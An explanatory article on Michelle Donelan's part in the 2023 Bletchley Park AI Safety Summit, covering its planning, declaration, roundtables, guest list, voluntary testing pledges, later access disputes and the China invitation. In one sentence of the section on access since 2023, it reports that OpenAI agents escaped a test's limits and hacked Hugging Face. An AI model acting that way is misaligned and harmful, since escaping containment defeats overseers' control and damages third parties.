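# Michelle Donelan's role at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

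## The summit and Donelan's part in running it

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire, where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German ciphers during the Second World War. About 150 ministers, company executives, academics and people from civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

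Michelle Donelan was the cabinet minister whose department dealt with AI. In February 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had made her the first Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, heading a new department of the same name (DSIT). She opened the summit, led its first day and chaired ministerial sessions on its second. It is harder to say how much of the summit she designed, and the answer depends a good deal on dates.

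On 4 September 2023 the UK government published five objectives for the meeting:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
- a continuing process for countries to work together on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas for joint research, including how to evaluate what models can do and which new standards would help
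- a demonstration that safe development lets AI do good around the world

The third is the only one aimed squarely at the companies, and Donelan took it for her own roundtable.

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because the definition is relative to existing models and sets no figure for computing power or test scores, the frontier moves whenever somebody builds a better model. In autumn 2023 the reference point was GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. The organisers also allowed some narrow systems, built for a single task, to be included if their capabilities were dangerous enough. They prioritised two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control, and critics objected to that choice.

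### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed a joint statement, which the UK published on the first morning. New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) identifies the main dangers of frontier AI as deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do things their makers and users did not want. The signatories see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and are most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

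The countries then agreed on a two-part agenda. First, they would identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, which they would maintain as the models improved. Second, each country would build its own policies in light of those risks, with more openness from developers, better ways of measuring and testing models, and more expertise inside government. They affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems bear "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

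The declaration is not binding. Matt Clifford, one of Britain's two negotiators, told MPs a week later, "It is not a treaty" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said it creates no formal obligations beyond the fact that the countries had said it in public. The wording supports his account. The signatories affirm, welcome, resolve and encourage, and they accept that national approaches may differ. They set no deadline for any policy, no danger threshold and no body to check on progress.

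On 9 November, Donelan told the House of Commons that the countries had "agreed on the protection of human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability" and other principles, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). In fact, the countries had welcomed the recognition that these matters need "to be addressed", which is much weaker.

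### Who did what before November

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington to meet President Biden. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him and five technology executives but not Donelan, who was on maternity leave from 28 April to 20 July while Chloe Smith held her post. The release also mentions a roundtable that the Science Secretary had recently held with senior AI leaders. If it took place in May, as the release implies, Smith hosted it.

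By late August the event had a venue and dates, and Sunak had appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's Representatives, a role diplomats call a sherpa. They would "spearhead talks and negotiations", according to the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, an investor in start-ups, and chaired ARIA, a state funder of research. Black was a civil servant on leave for a university fellowship.

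Donelan's visible work began at about the same time, with a roundtable she hosted for civil society groups in the last week of August. In the first week of September she launched what the government called formal engagement, though according to the announcement, Clifford and Black started the discussions with countries and frontier companies. She continued to hold bilateral meetings herself. On 19 September her department reported to Parliament on the preparations in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023). It also disclosed that Clifford would take on a further role as vice-chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team of researchers that DSIT had set up to test advanced models. Clifford and Donelan each had a session for questions from the public, his on X on 2 October and hers on LinkedIn on 16 October.

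Two days before the summit opened, Donelan spoke at the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summit. She conceded that experts disagreed about what AI might become, but argued that "the greatest risk of all is us doing nothing" (*Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*).

On 13 November, at the Brookings Institution in Washington, Camille Busette of Brookings introduced Donelan as the "architect of that summit" (Brookings Institution, *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit*, 2023). The word was partly a courtesy to a guest, and it does not fit well with the timeline of how the summit came about. Clifford told MPs that the Prime Minister "decided to hold the summit, in the summer", and the announcement fell in the middle of Donelan's leave. A minister on leave can still influence decisions, but no official account of this one includes her.

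Donelan's own claim at Brookings was narrower. "When we decided to hold the summit," she said, she wanted it to add to existing international work and not cut across it, so it concentrated on the frontier. The government's wording gives this some support. In June the summit was to consider the risks of AI "including frontier systems". By 4 September it was to focus on risks that the most powerful systems create or make significantly worse. Donelan came back in July, between these two statements, so she may well have pushed for the narrower scope. But Clifford and Black also took up their posts between June and September, and the documents do not show whose idea it was.

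Emran Mian, the DSIT director general who appeared beside Clifford, told the same MPs that Donelan and Sunak had both given the summit "a massive amount of time". Clifford praised the department's AI staff, whom he had worked with for ten weeks. It seems that Sunak commissioned the summit, his representatives led the negotiations, and Donelan's department did much of the organising. Donelan had the largest speaking and chairing role on the first day.

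### The first day

Donelan spoke first on 1 November, ahead of comments from countries with leading AI industries and from the Taskforce. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, she called the release of ChatGPT a year earlier "a Sputnik moment in humanity's history", after the Soviet satellite that startled the West in 1957 and started the space race. She said the progress had come as a surprise, and money was now pouring into systems that might help to cure cancer, or might concentrate power in a few hands and threaten international security. She meant the comparison hopefully, since Sputnik had led to new institutions and eventually to the moon landings.

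People in the room disagreed about whether, how and when the worst risks would materialise. Donelan did not try to settle this, but argued that everyone there had a responsibility to make sure they never did, and should not leave the matter to "chance, neglect, or to private actors alone". She said some harms were already hurting people and that advances at the frontier made them worse. On more contentious harms, she quoted I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The day's task was to move the argument from speculation towards evidence, and Taskforce researchers were there to give demonstrations.

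This is a sound enough argument for holding a meeting. It is less useful for deciding what to do afterwards, because a duty to prevent risks of unknown likelihood does not determine how much a government should spend or how far it should restrict a company.

Donelan cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as a precedent for success. She said governments had agreed it within two years of the discovery of the hole over Antarctica and had then changed how private firms behaved. The comparison is awkward because the Protocol is binding law with a timetable for cutting named substances, while the Bletchley Declaration is not binding and has no timetable. Donelan did present the Declaration as only a foundation. She called it a landmark, then told delegates not to "remain comfortable with this Overton window", the range of policies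 that politicians regard as respectable at a given moment.

In the speech, Donelan became the first to announce the Declaration, as City A.M.'s *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope* reported that day. She also announced the next two hosts, South Korea in six months and France in a year. The Korean meeting took place in May 2024 with Britain as co-host, as a minister told the Commons in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

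Delegates then split into roundtables, four in the morning on risks and four in the afternoon on what to do about them. The notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) list the subjects and chairs.

| | Subject | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse of frontier AI | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian innovation minister |
| 2 | Unpredictable advances in capability | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
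| 3 | Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean communications minister |
| 4 | Integration of frontier AI into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute |
| 5 | What developers should do to scale capability responsibly | Michelle Donelan |
| 6 | What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| 7 | What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment |
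| 8 | What scientists should do | Angela McLean, UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser |

Nobody from the British government chaired a session on the risks themselves. Zeng's group expected further surprises from new models, and warned that a developer who releases a model openly cannot withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. In the afternoon, Finlay's group said that regulation can drive innovation, while Cuéllar's set priorities for the next year, including a coordinated approach to testing. The notes from McLean's group of scientists begin, "Current models are not the answer." The group wanted new designs with off switches that nobody can remove, and wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with the companies that sell the models.

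The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the programme dated 16 October, also lists closing remarks from Donelan, the Secretary of State, at the end of the day, after a panel on AI in education.

Donelan "led the first day" of the summit, according to *Key announcements from the Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) by the technology trade association techUK. She opened the proceedings and was due to close them, but she chaired only one session, one of the eight roundtables, so it would be imprecise to say without qualification that she chaired the day. The summit's formal chair was the United Kingdom as a country, and the government issued the Chair's Summary and the roundtable notes in that capacity, stating that the notes were not UK policy. The official host was Sunak, according to the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

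### Her roundtable and the smoke alarm

That roundtable dealt with responsible capability scaling. Scaling a model means making it more capable, mostly by training it with more data and computing power. To do this responsibly, in the government's sense, a developer must first decide which abilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them, what safeguards each level of danger requires, and who in the company is accountable for the decision.

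A company might decide in advance that if testing shows its next model can give real help with making a biological weapon, it will take specified steps, such as tightening security or halting the release. If it waits until the model is finished to decide how cautious to be, it will be under commercial pressure to release it. Clifford pointed out to MPs that every month spent testing a finished model is a month in which customers do not have it.

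Donelan compared this to a smoke alarm, first in a pre-summit interview carried by Storyfa and again in the Commons. She said companies should search for risks, but also "have a response to the risk" and know at what level that response begins.

The first half of the comparison works well because an alarm goes off at a level somebody set beforehand, whatever the people in the house would prefer at the time. The second half works less well because an alarm does not put out the fire, so the response, which Donelan rightly stressed, has to come from elsewhere. Householders also do not usually calibrate their own alarms, whereas developers in 2023 were writing their own thresholds. The UK government had offered them guidance just before the summit in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, but as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies. Seven of these companies, including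 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had published their safety policies on 27 October.

Her roundtable saw the difficulty. The participants did not agree on how far anyone should scale capabilities, or on whether scaling was inevitable, though they did agree on the need to prepare for the risks. They credited the companies with significant progress on safety policies and then said that these had to develop further, and that the work "must be put in place in months, not years". Even good company policies were "just the baseline". They did not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate, and standard benchmarks would have to come from trusted outsiders such as the new British and American AI Safety Institutes. (The British one was the Taskforce under a new name and with long-term funding.)

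The rest of the notes cover developers' duties, whatever their thresholds. Strong cybersecurity, built in from the design stage, was a foundation for all these duties. Developers also had a "unique responsibility" to help others understand the technology, by cooperating in safety research and sharing data on how people use their systems. The participants doubted that any of these measures would be enough alone. They thought society might need other ways to become more resilient, to prepare for a world where capable AI is everywhere.

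Officials discussed the key points in these notes with each chair, so "months, not years" was a conclusion of the meeting Donelan chaired, not a deadline her government imposed. A week later in the Commons, she showed less urgency about the regulation part of that conclusion. Matt Rodda, for Labour, asked what would happen if a company changed its mind about a voluntary commitment, and complained that the King's Speech included a bill on pedicabs but none on frontier AI. Donelan named no mechanism. She answered that a law would take about a year, that the next models would arrive within six months, and that ministers needed to understand the risks before they legislated. She acknowledged to Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, that "we will eventually have to legislate". Her point about speed is a good reason to seek voluntary agreements first, but it does not explain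 why the government could not have started on a bill at the same time.

### The second day

On 2 November the summit ran on two tracks. Sunak met a smaller group of allied governments and companies, and the meeting produced an agreement on testing models before release. Donelan chaired the other track, to which ministers from all 28 countries were invited. Clifford told MPs that its main product was a commitment to a "State of the Science" report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it carries. DSIT commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the writing. Clifford cautiously compared the idea to the UN's climate science panel. The House of Lords Library says the countries that attended Bletchley commissioned the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of this work.

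According to the notes on the day's ministerial sessions in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), Donelan chaired one session alone and another with James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, led a session on priorities up to 2028.

In Donelan's own session, ministers discussed the next steps for the report, including nominations to its advisory panel, and then turned to elections. They judged that frontier AI makes it easier to start producing disinformation and increases its volume and realism. Some worried about deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people, in the many elections due over the following year. They called for rapid action and thought it could succeed only if governments and industry coordinated, but the notes record no specific measure. Donelan said at Brookings that she had led this conversation "personally",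 and the notes support this. She planned to pursue it with her American counterparts that week.

In the session with Cleverly, ministers discussed opportunities that AI already offered or might soon offer: catching fraud, translating languages, preparing for floods and fires, diagnosing cancer, and making food supply chains more efficient. The session was titled "Creating actions and next steps for future collaboration", but the notes record no actions, only these benefits and an appeal to work together.

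## Who was invited, and whether industry led the summit

Bletchley Park is a small venue, and the organisers wanted a focused meeting. Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit for Sunak, wrote on X that about 100 people would attend, split roughly between cabinet ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. This meant "very tough decisions about invitations", as UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but Clifford said the companies there would be those "building the most powerful models". He denied that this would "pull up the drawbridge" behind the leading firms, and said the aim was to scrutinise the companies whose systems might be dangerous.

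It is not known whether Donelan chose any of the invitees, though she claimed some credit for the mix. At a hearing that December, transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), she told MPs "we were really clear" that the summit needed civil society, academics and scientists. She also said people had raised the drawbridge worry with her soon after she took the job, and that she had worked hard to engage with a cross-section of them.

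### The guest list

The UK government published a list of confirmed attendees and last updated it on 31 October, the day before the summit. It lists 120 organisations, not counting the British government, and does not name individuals.

| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND Corporation, University of Oxford |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Nvidia, Hugging Face |
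| Governments besides the UK | 27 | United States, Kenya, Ukraine |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, OECD, European Commission |

Industry therefore made up a third of the list. The categories are loose. Cohere for AI, the research arm of the company Cohere, and ARIA, which Clifford chaired, are listed under academia and civil society, while Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and the trade association techUK are listed under industry. Reclassifying such organisations would change the totals by only a handful and leave companies well short of a majority. No trade union appears in any category.

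The guest list and the UK together make 28 governments, the same number as first agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The two groups differ slightly because New Zealand is on the guest list but did not join the Declaration until 2024.

UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* found that 20 of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. Of the 34 technology companies it counted, 18 were large and established, and 16 were start-ups and scale-ups, mostly older and larger ones. "Dominate" is a strong word for half, though the American bodies included most of the companies building frontier models. The list shows that the organisers did not stick to Clifford's rule. Graphcore designed chips, Trail of Bits audits software security and Helsing makes military AI, and none of them was building the most powerful general-purpose models.

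About 150 people attended, 50% more than Clifford had planned for. The list does not show how many of them each organisation sent. In January 2024 the Labour MP Andrew Western asked Donelan to publish the attendees' names. Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister, replied that the UK government would publish a more detailed list "in due course", once officials had dealt with data protection. It is unclear whether it ever did.

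### The unions' letter and the other complaints

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, which campaigns for people to have a say over data, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" while a few corporations sought to shape the rules. They called it a "closed-door event", a phrase that UNI Global Union reproduced, and objected to its focus on remote risks. They also described the involvement of civil society as "selective and limited", according to the extract in the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*.

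Ekklesia lists the TUC, the American AFL-CIO and the European and international confederations among the signatories, which together represent tens of millions of workers. Computer Weekly adds Amnesty International, Liberty, the Open Data Institute and Mozilla. The Mozilla Foundation was on the guest list, so not every signatory had been left out of the summit. In its *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023), the shop workers' union Usdaw stated its central demand, that the workers whom AI affects most should be represented.

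The government generally answered that it had listened to people elsewhere. By its own count, it and its partners held 24 events before the summit, with ministers at most of them. The partners included the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, but no union. In its summary of these events, which opens with Donelan's thanks, the government wrote that the views "helped shape the conversation". It also wrote that it had invited these views after publishing the summit's five objectives. People at the events could therefore add to the discussion, but they were too late to influence the summit's purpose.

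When Donelan reported to the Commons on 9 November, nobody asked about the unions, and she did not mention them. MPs spoke for two other groups in the exchanges that Parallel Parliament reproduces.

Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, asked why the summit had excluded the creative industries, for which he thought AI was an existential issue. He said they had been given only "the sop of a side roundtable", which the platforms would not attend. Donelan answered that a two-day meeting about frontier AI could not include everybody. She and other ministers had attended roundtables with the sector beforehand, and her department was bringing creative and AI companies together to write a code of practice. Her point about the limits of a two-day meeting is fair, but the sector's dispute was with the AI companies, and a roundtable without them could do little to settle it.

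Richard Thomson of the Scottish National Party (SNP) said the government seemed to have actively excluded the devolved administrations, and asked for an assurance that it would not do so again. Donelan said that she had met her Scottish and Welsh counterparts days before the summit, that AI was "not a devolved matter", and that the UK government had represented the people of Scotland. When Deidre Brock, also of the SNP, called these "excuses", Donelan repeated them. She never gave Thomson the assurance he had asked for. Donelan had good grounds for saying that AI policy was not devolved, but Scotland and Wales run their own hospitals and schools, and she repeatedly told MPs that these were where AI would do most good.

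Smaller companies complained mainly to the press. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that executives of medium-sized listed companies were frustrated that they had no way to take part. Lewis Liu, who ran the software company Eigen Technologies, told Verdict that Big Tech's priorities seemed to be driving the agenda. Donelan replied at the December hearing that the businesses at the summit had "from five employees up to thousands". This is plausible, since the guest list includes several young companies, but the presence of a few small firms did not mean that small firms in general were represented.

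### Chairs and closed rooms

The complaints about invitations do not settle whether industry led the summit, because a government can leave out the unions and still restrain the companies. At least formally, industry did not lead the first day, since none of the eight roundtable chairs worked for an AI company. The chair closest to industry was Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI. Large technology companies founded the Partnership, but academic and civil society groups also belong to it.

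The organisers kept the press out of these sessions, but Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, described them afterwards to Computer Weekly. She said companies had presented safety policies that "sound very nice", but compared this to schoolchildren marking their own homework. Many of the researchers, campaigners and officials there, she said, had told the companies it was not good enough. By her account, the companies do not seem to have controlled the meeting. Van Huffelen wanted regulation as fast as possible, and more trade unionists and "ordinary people" at future summits.

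The critics have a better case on the second day. The statement from Sunak's meeting on model testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, but no university, charity or union. Companies were therefore the only participants from outside government in the summit's most important negotiation. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, co-wrote an article that month criticising the summit for putting big tech's input ahead of civil society's (the Open Markets Institute's *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth*). That is a reasonable description of the second day, but the meeting on testing was the Prime Minister's session, and Donelan was chairing the parallel one for ministers.

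### What the companies agreed to

Companies can also lead a summit by ensuring that it requires little of them. The government presented two results of the Bletchley summit as commitments from industry, and both were voluntary.

Seven leading companies published their safety policies just before the summit. Donelan told the science committee that she had asked for these herself, and it was the first time anyone had seen the policies of all the top frontier companies. Outsiders could compare them with the government's list of possible safety measures and push the weaker companies to improve. This was a real gain, and of everything industry did for the summit, it is what Donelan can most clearly take credit for. But the companies still control their own policies and can change them.

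The other was the agreement on pre-deployment testing, in which a government body tests a model before the public gets it. Donelan told the Commons this was "truly a game changer". The statement itself is more modest: participants acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, and that developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also evaluate the models "developed within their countries", under their own laws. They planned to share the results, where it was safe to do so, with other countries where a model would be used. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, which was to have its tests ready for the next generation of models.

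No company promises in the statement to hand over a model. The participants did not define which models counted, set a date, or agree what would happen if a model did badly. Axios noted the first two gaps the next day. Yet in its summary as chair, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. Donelan told the science committee in December that the companies had "voluntarily signed up" to allow it. They may have given her assurances in private, but in public they had only endorsed the idea. A UK government press release was more accurate when it described a move away from leaving responsibility for safety "solely with the companies".

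### The argument over legislation

Labour criticised this weakness on 9 November. Matt Rodda asked about companies that change their minds and how the government would compel a newly founded company to join. Labour wanted binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Donelan relied on her argument that a law would come too late for the next models, and assured the House that those models would be tested before release.

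Greg Clark asked about a narrower law at the science committee's December hearing. In March the government had said it expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have regard to its AI principles. Clark asked how a one-clause bill imposing that duty could stifle innovation. Donelan said it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect alone, and that the government needed to understand the risks first. This does not really answer him, since a duty to consider principles already published did not depend on knowing what the next model could do. Clark's clause would not have helped Rodda, though, because it would have bound regulators and not developers.

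### Access to models since 2023

For some time, voluntary access seems to have worked with at least one leading company. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. This implies that the institute had regular access until then, but it doesn't show how early that access began or how much the testers could do with it.

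Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, reported that 60 British parliamentarians had already accused the company of breaking a related pledge, which Google made at the Korean summit in 2024, by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. That pledge concerned publishing information, not giving testers access, but it was also voluntary, and the parliamentarians responded with an open letter.

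Anthropic's decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had checked them. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain would keep its early access after all, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). He was "very confident" about the latest models but would not promise the arrangement would last, because Britain was relying on "someone else's technology".

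Rodda had worried that a company might change its mind. In the White House episode, a foreign government stepped in instead. The 2023 statement offered little protection against that, because it gave each government responsibility for the testing of models developed in its own country, and most of the participating companies were American.

A British law might not have prevented this. *Guardrails for growth*, published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then decide not to sell it there. The committee still lists the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in the UK's framework. It credits voluntary cooperation with making the institute's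 work possible, but says this cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

Three years after Donelan said a law would take about a year, Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. Her party was in office for only the first eight months of that time. Labour had demanded binding rules in opposition, but it let its own bill slip in 2025. Computing's *Kicking the can* quotes a party source who described the bill as "properly in the background".

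The Commons science committee has raised Rodda's question again. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026, after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. She asked whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" or whether the government was considering legal requirements (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) told the business committee, which had written to him separately, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

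### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Onwurah's letter also called it "a clear conflict of interest" for Clifford to go on chairing ARIA, as he intended, when he had just joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. The science minister replied that officials had learned of his plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA, though he was to stay until 6 November to allow a handover. He said he did not want the new job to become a distraction. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, thought the facts fitted either version.

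According to an unnamed report, Clifford's new manager is Tino Cuéllar, who chaired one of the Bletchley roundtables and joined Anthropic in August 2026. Penfrat (2026) quoted the report on social media under the words "the beautiful revolving door".

The job Clifford took almost three years later is poor evidence of how he treated Anthropic in 2023. The company was one of 40 industry bodies on the guest list and one of ten companies in the testing talks, and any organiser looking for the makers of the most powerful models would have invited it. To show favouritism, a critic would need evidence from the time, such as talks about a job or better terms than Anthropic's rivals got. Onwurah made no such allegation, and her questions were about ARIA in 2026.

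The appointment does show that governments and AI companies recruit from a small circle. In December 2023, when MPs asked about conflicts of interest at the new institute, Donelan had told them people said everyone who truly understood frontier AI could fit "into one train carriage", and that anyone with the right knowledge would naturally have some conflicts. Her permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, said the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had agreed to sell his relevant shareholdings at a personal cost. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour member, asked whether the department would publish the interests of the institute's leaders. Munby said it would not usually go beyond the normal rules for civil servants and public appointments.

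## The invitation to China

The invitation to China was the summit's most contested. Sunak first planned a meeting of like-minded countries, then invited China and explained the decision throughout the autumn. Donelan defended the invitation strongly, but mostly after the summit.

### From like-minded countries to an invitation

By 8 June, the day after Sunak announced the summit, senior Conservative MPs were urging him to invite China because they thought rules for AI would need worldwide support (Devlin, 2023, *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*).

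Sunak took a narrower view in July, when the Commons Liaison Committee asked him whether the summit would be open to all nations. The questioner was thinking of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members include China and Russia. Sunak said an equivalent for AI was a long way off, and that for now it was sensible to discuss AI with "like-minded countries" (The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says*). He added that AI "doesn't respect national borders", which ministers later gave as a reason for including China.

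By mid-September the government was hinting that China could come. On 18 September the state-owned China Daily (2023) mocked the government's "flip-flopping" and blamed Washington for an offer to let China attend only "in some capacity". China Daily called it ludicrous for a Chinese delegation to wait while like-minded countries made the decisions. The newspaper is a partisan source on whether Washington objected, but Britain did later exclude China from some meetings.

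James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, confirmed the invitation the next day. He said Britain could not keep its public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech" (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*). The timing was awkward because the public had just learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing, an accusation he denied. Reporters asked Sunak's spokesman whether China now counted as like-minded. He replied that it was an authoritarian country and "a significant challenge", and that Britain would engage with it only when that served the British people.

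Ministers had still not decided what China would attend. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, told the Financial Times at the UN General Assembly that the government was "working through" the details. He did not think there could be "meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China".

On 26 October Dowden confirmed that China had accepted (LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023)). By then Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had written to ask him to withdraw the invitation. According to Forrest and Devlin's *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023), she said the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people and saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security. She argued that the concerns that had led Dowden to strip the Chinese company Huawei of its role in Britain's 5G network should have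 guided the guest list too. She also said that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit.

Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China only made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, a Conservative on the foreign affairs committee who had pushed for a tougher line on China, called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted that China might find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out before talks had started.

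Sunak replied in a speech the same day that there could be no serious strategy "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". He conceded that he could not be completely certain China would attend. His position was compatible with most of Truss's letter, since a government can try to engage a country it doesn't trust, but it left open her question about what China's signature would be worth.

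### Whose decision it was

Sunak spoke of the invitation as his own choice. He said it might not have been the easy thing to do, "but it was the right ...". HuffPost UK also described it as the Prime Minister's decision. Cleverly announced the invitation, and the Prime Minister's Representatives negotiated the terms of China's participation.

Donelan said little in public about the invitation before the summit. On a visit to Bletchley Park in late September, she would not say whether China had accepted, and told reporters the government would not give a "running commentary" on who was coming (The Independent's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’ at summit*).

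In Parliament, an MP asked Donelan's department what assessment it had made of the invitation's effect on national security. Parallel Parliament's *China* (2023) reproduces the 17 October reply from Paul Scully, one of her junior ministers. He largely repeated Cleverly's position that Britain would protect its institutions, align with its partners and engage where it was in the national interest.

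On 30 October Donelan told the AI Fringe that Britain was among the top three nations for AI, "brushing shoulders with the US and China". She was boasting about Britain, but the government's case for inviting China rested on the same ranking. Sunak and Cleverly made that case in public, although she may have argued for it within government.

### Wu Zhaohui at Bletchley

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. Donelan presided over the opening session on 1 November, where Wu shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Two weeks earlier, Raimondo's department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Raimondo told delegates that countries could compete vigorously but still had to look for "global solutions to global problems", according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

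Some of Wu's requests would have suited the British organisers well. He called for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and said AI should always remain under human control (RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023)).

His other points were harder for the hosts and the Americans to accept. He defended the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and adapt them, and he said all nations had the right to develop and use AI. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the second point as a reference to the chip restrictions. The roundtable that his compatriot Yi Zeng chaired the same day was more wary of open release.

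The delegation also wanted developing countries to have more say in how the world governs AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. It promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched in Beijing on 18 October, and planned bilateral talks. In its summary as chair, the UK government listed the initiative among other countries' and regions' efforts, including a South Korean proposal and a Latin American declaration.

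Wu came with Chinese foreign ministry officials and representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent (The Mainstream's *China’s Vice Science and Technology Minister Attends UK AI Security Summit*).

China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, but its motives are debatable. Several Chinese academics, including the eminent computer scientist Andrew Yao, co-wrote a paper dated 26 October that called for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that they had cleared it with officials. He told Henshall that this might mean Beijing was worried about the risks, or that it was talking about safety to gain time to catch up. Either motive could also explain why China agreed to the Declaration.

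### The dispute over the second day

Before the summit, Forrest and Devlin reported that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day. On 1 November Dowden told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". On 2 November Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. Sunak did not directly answer a journalist who asked why he had excluded China.

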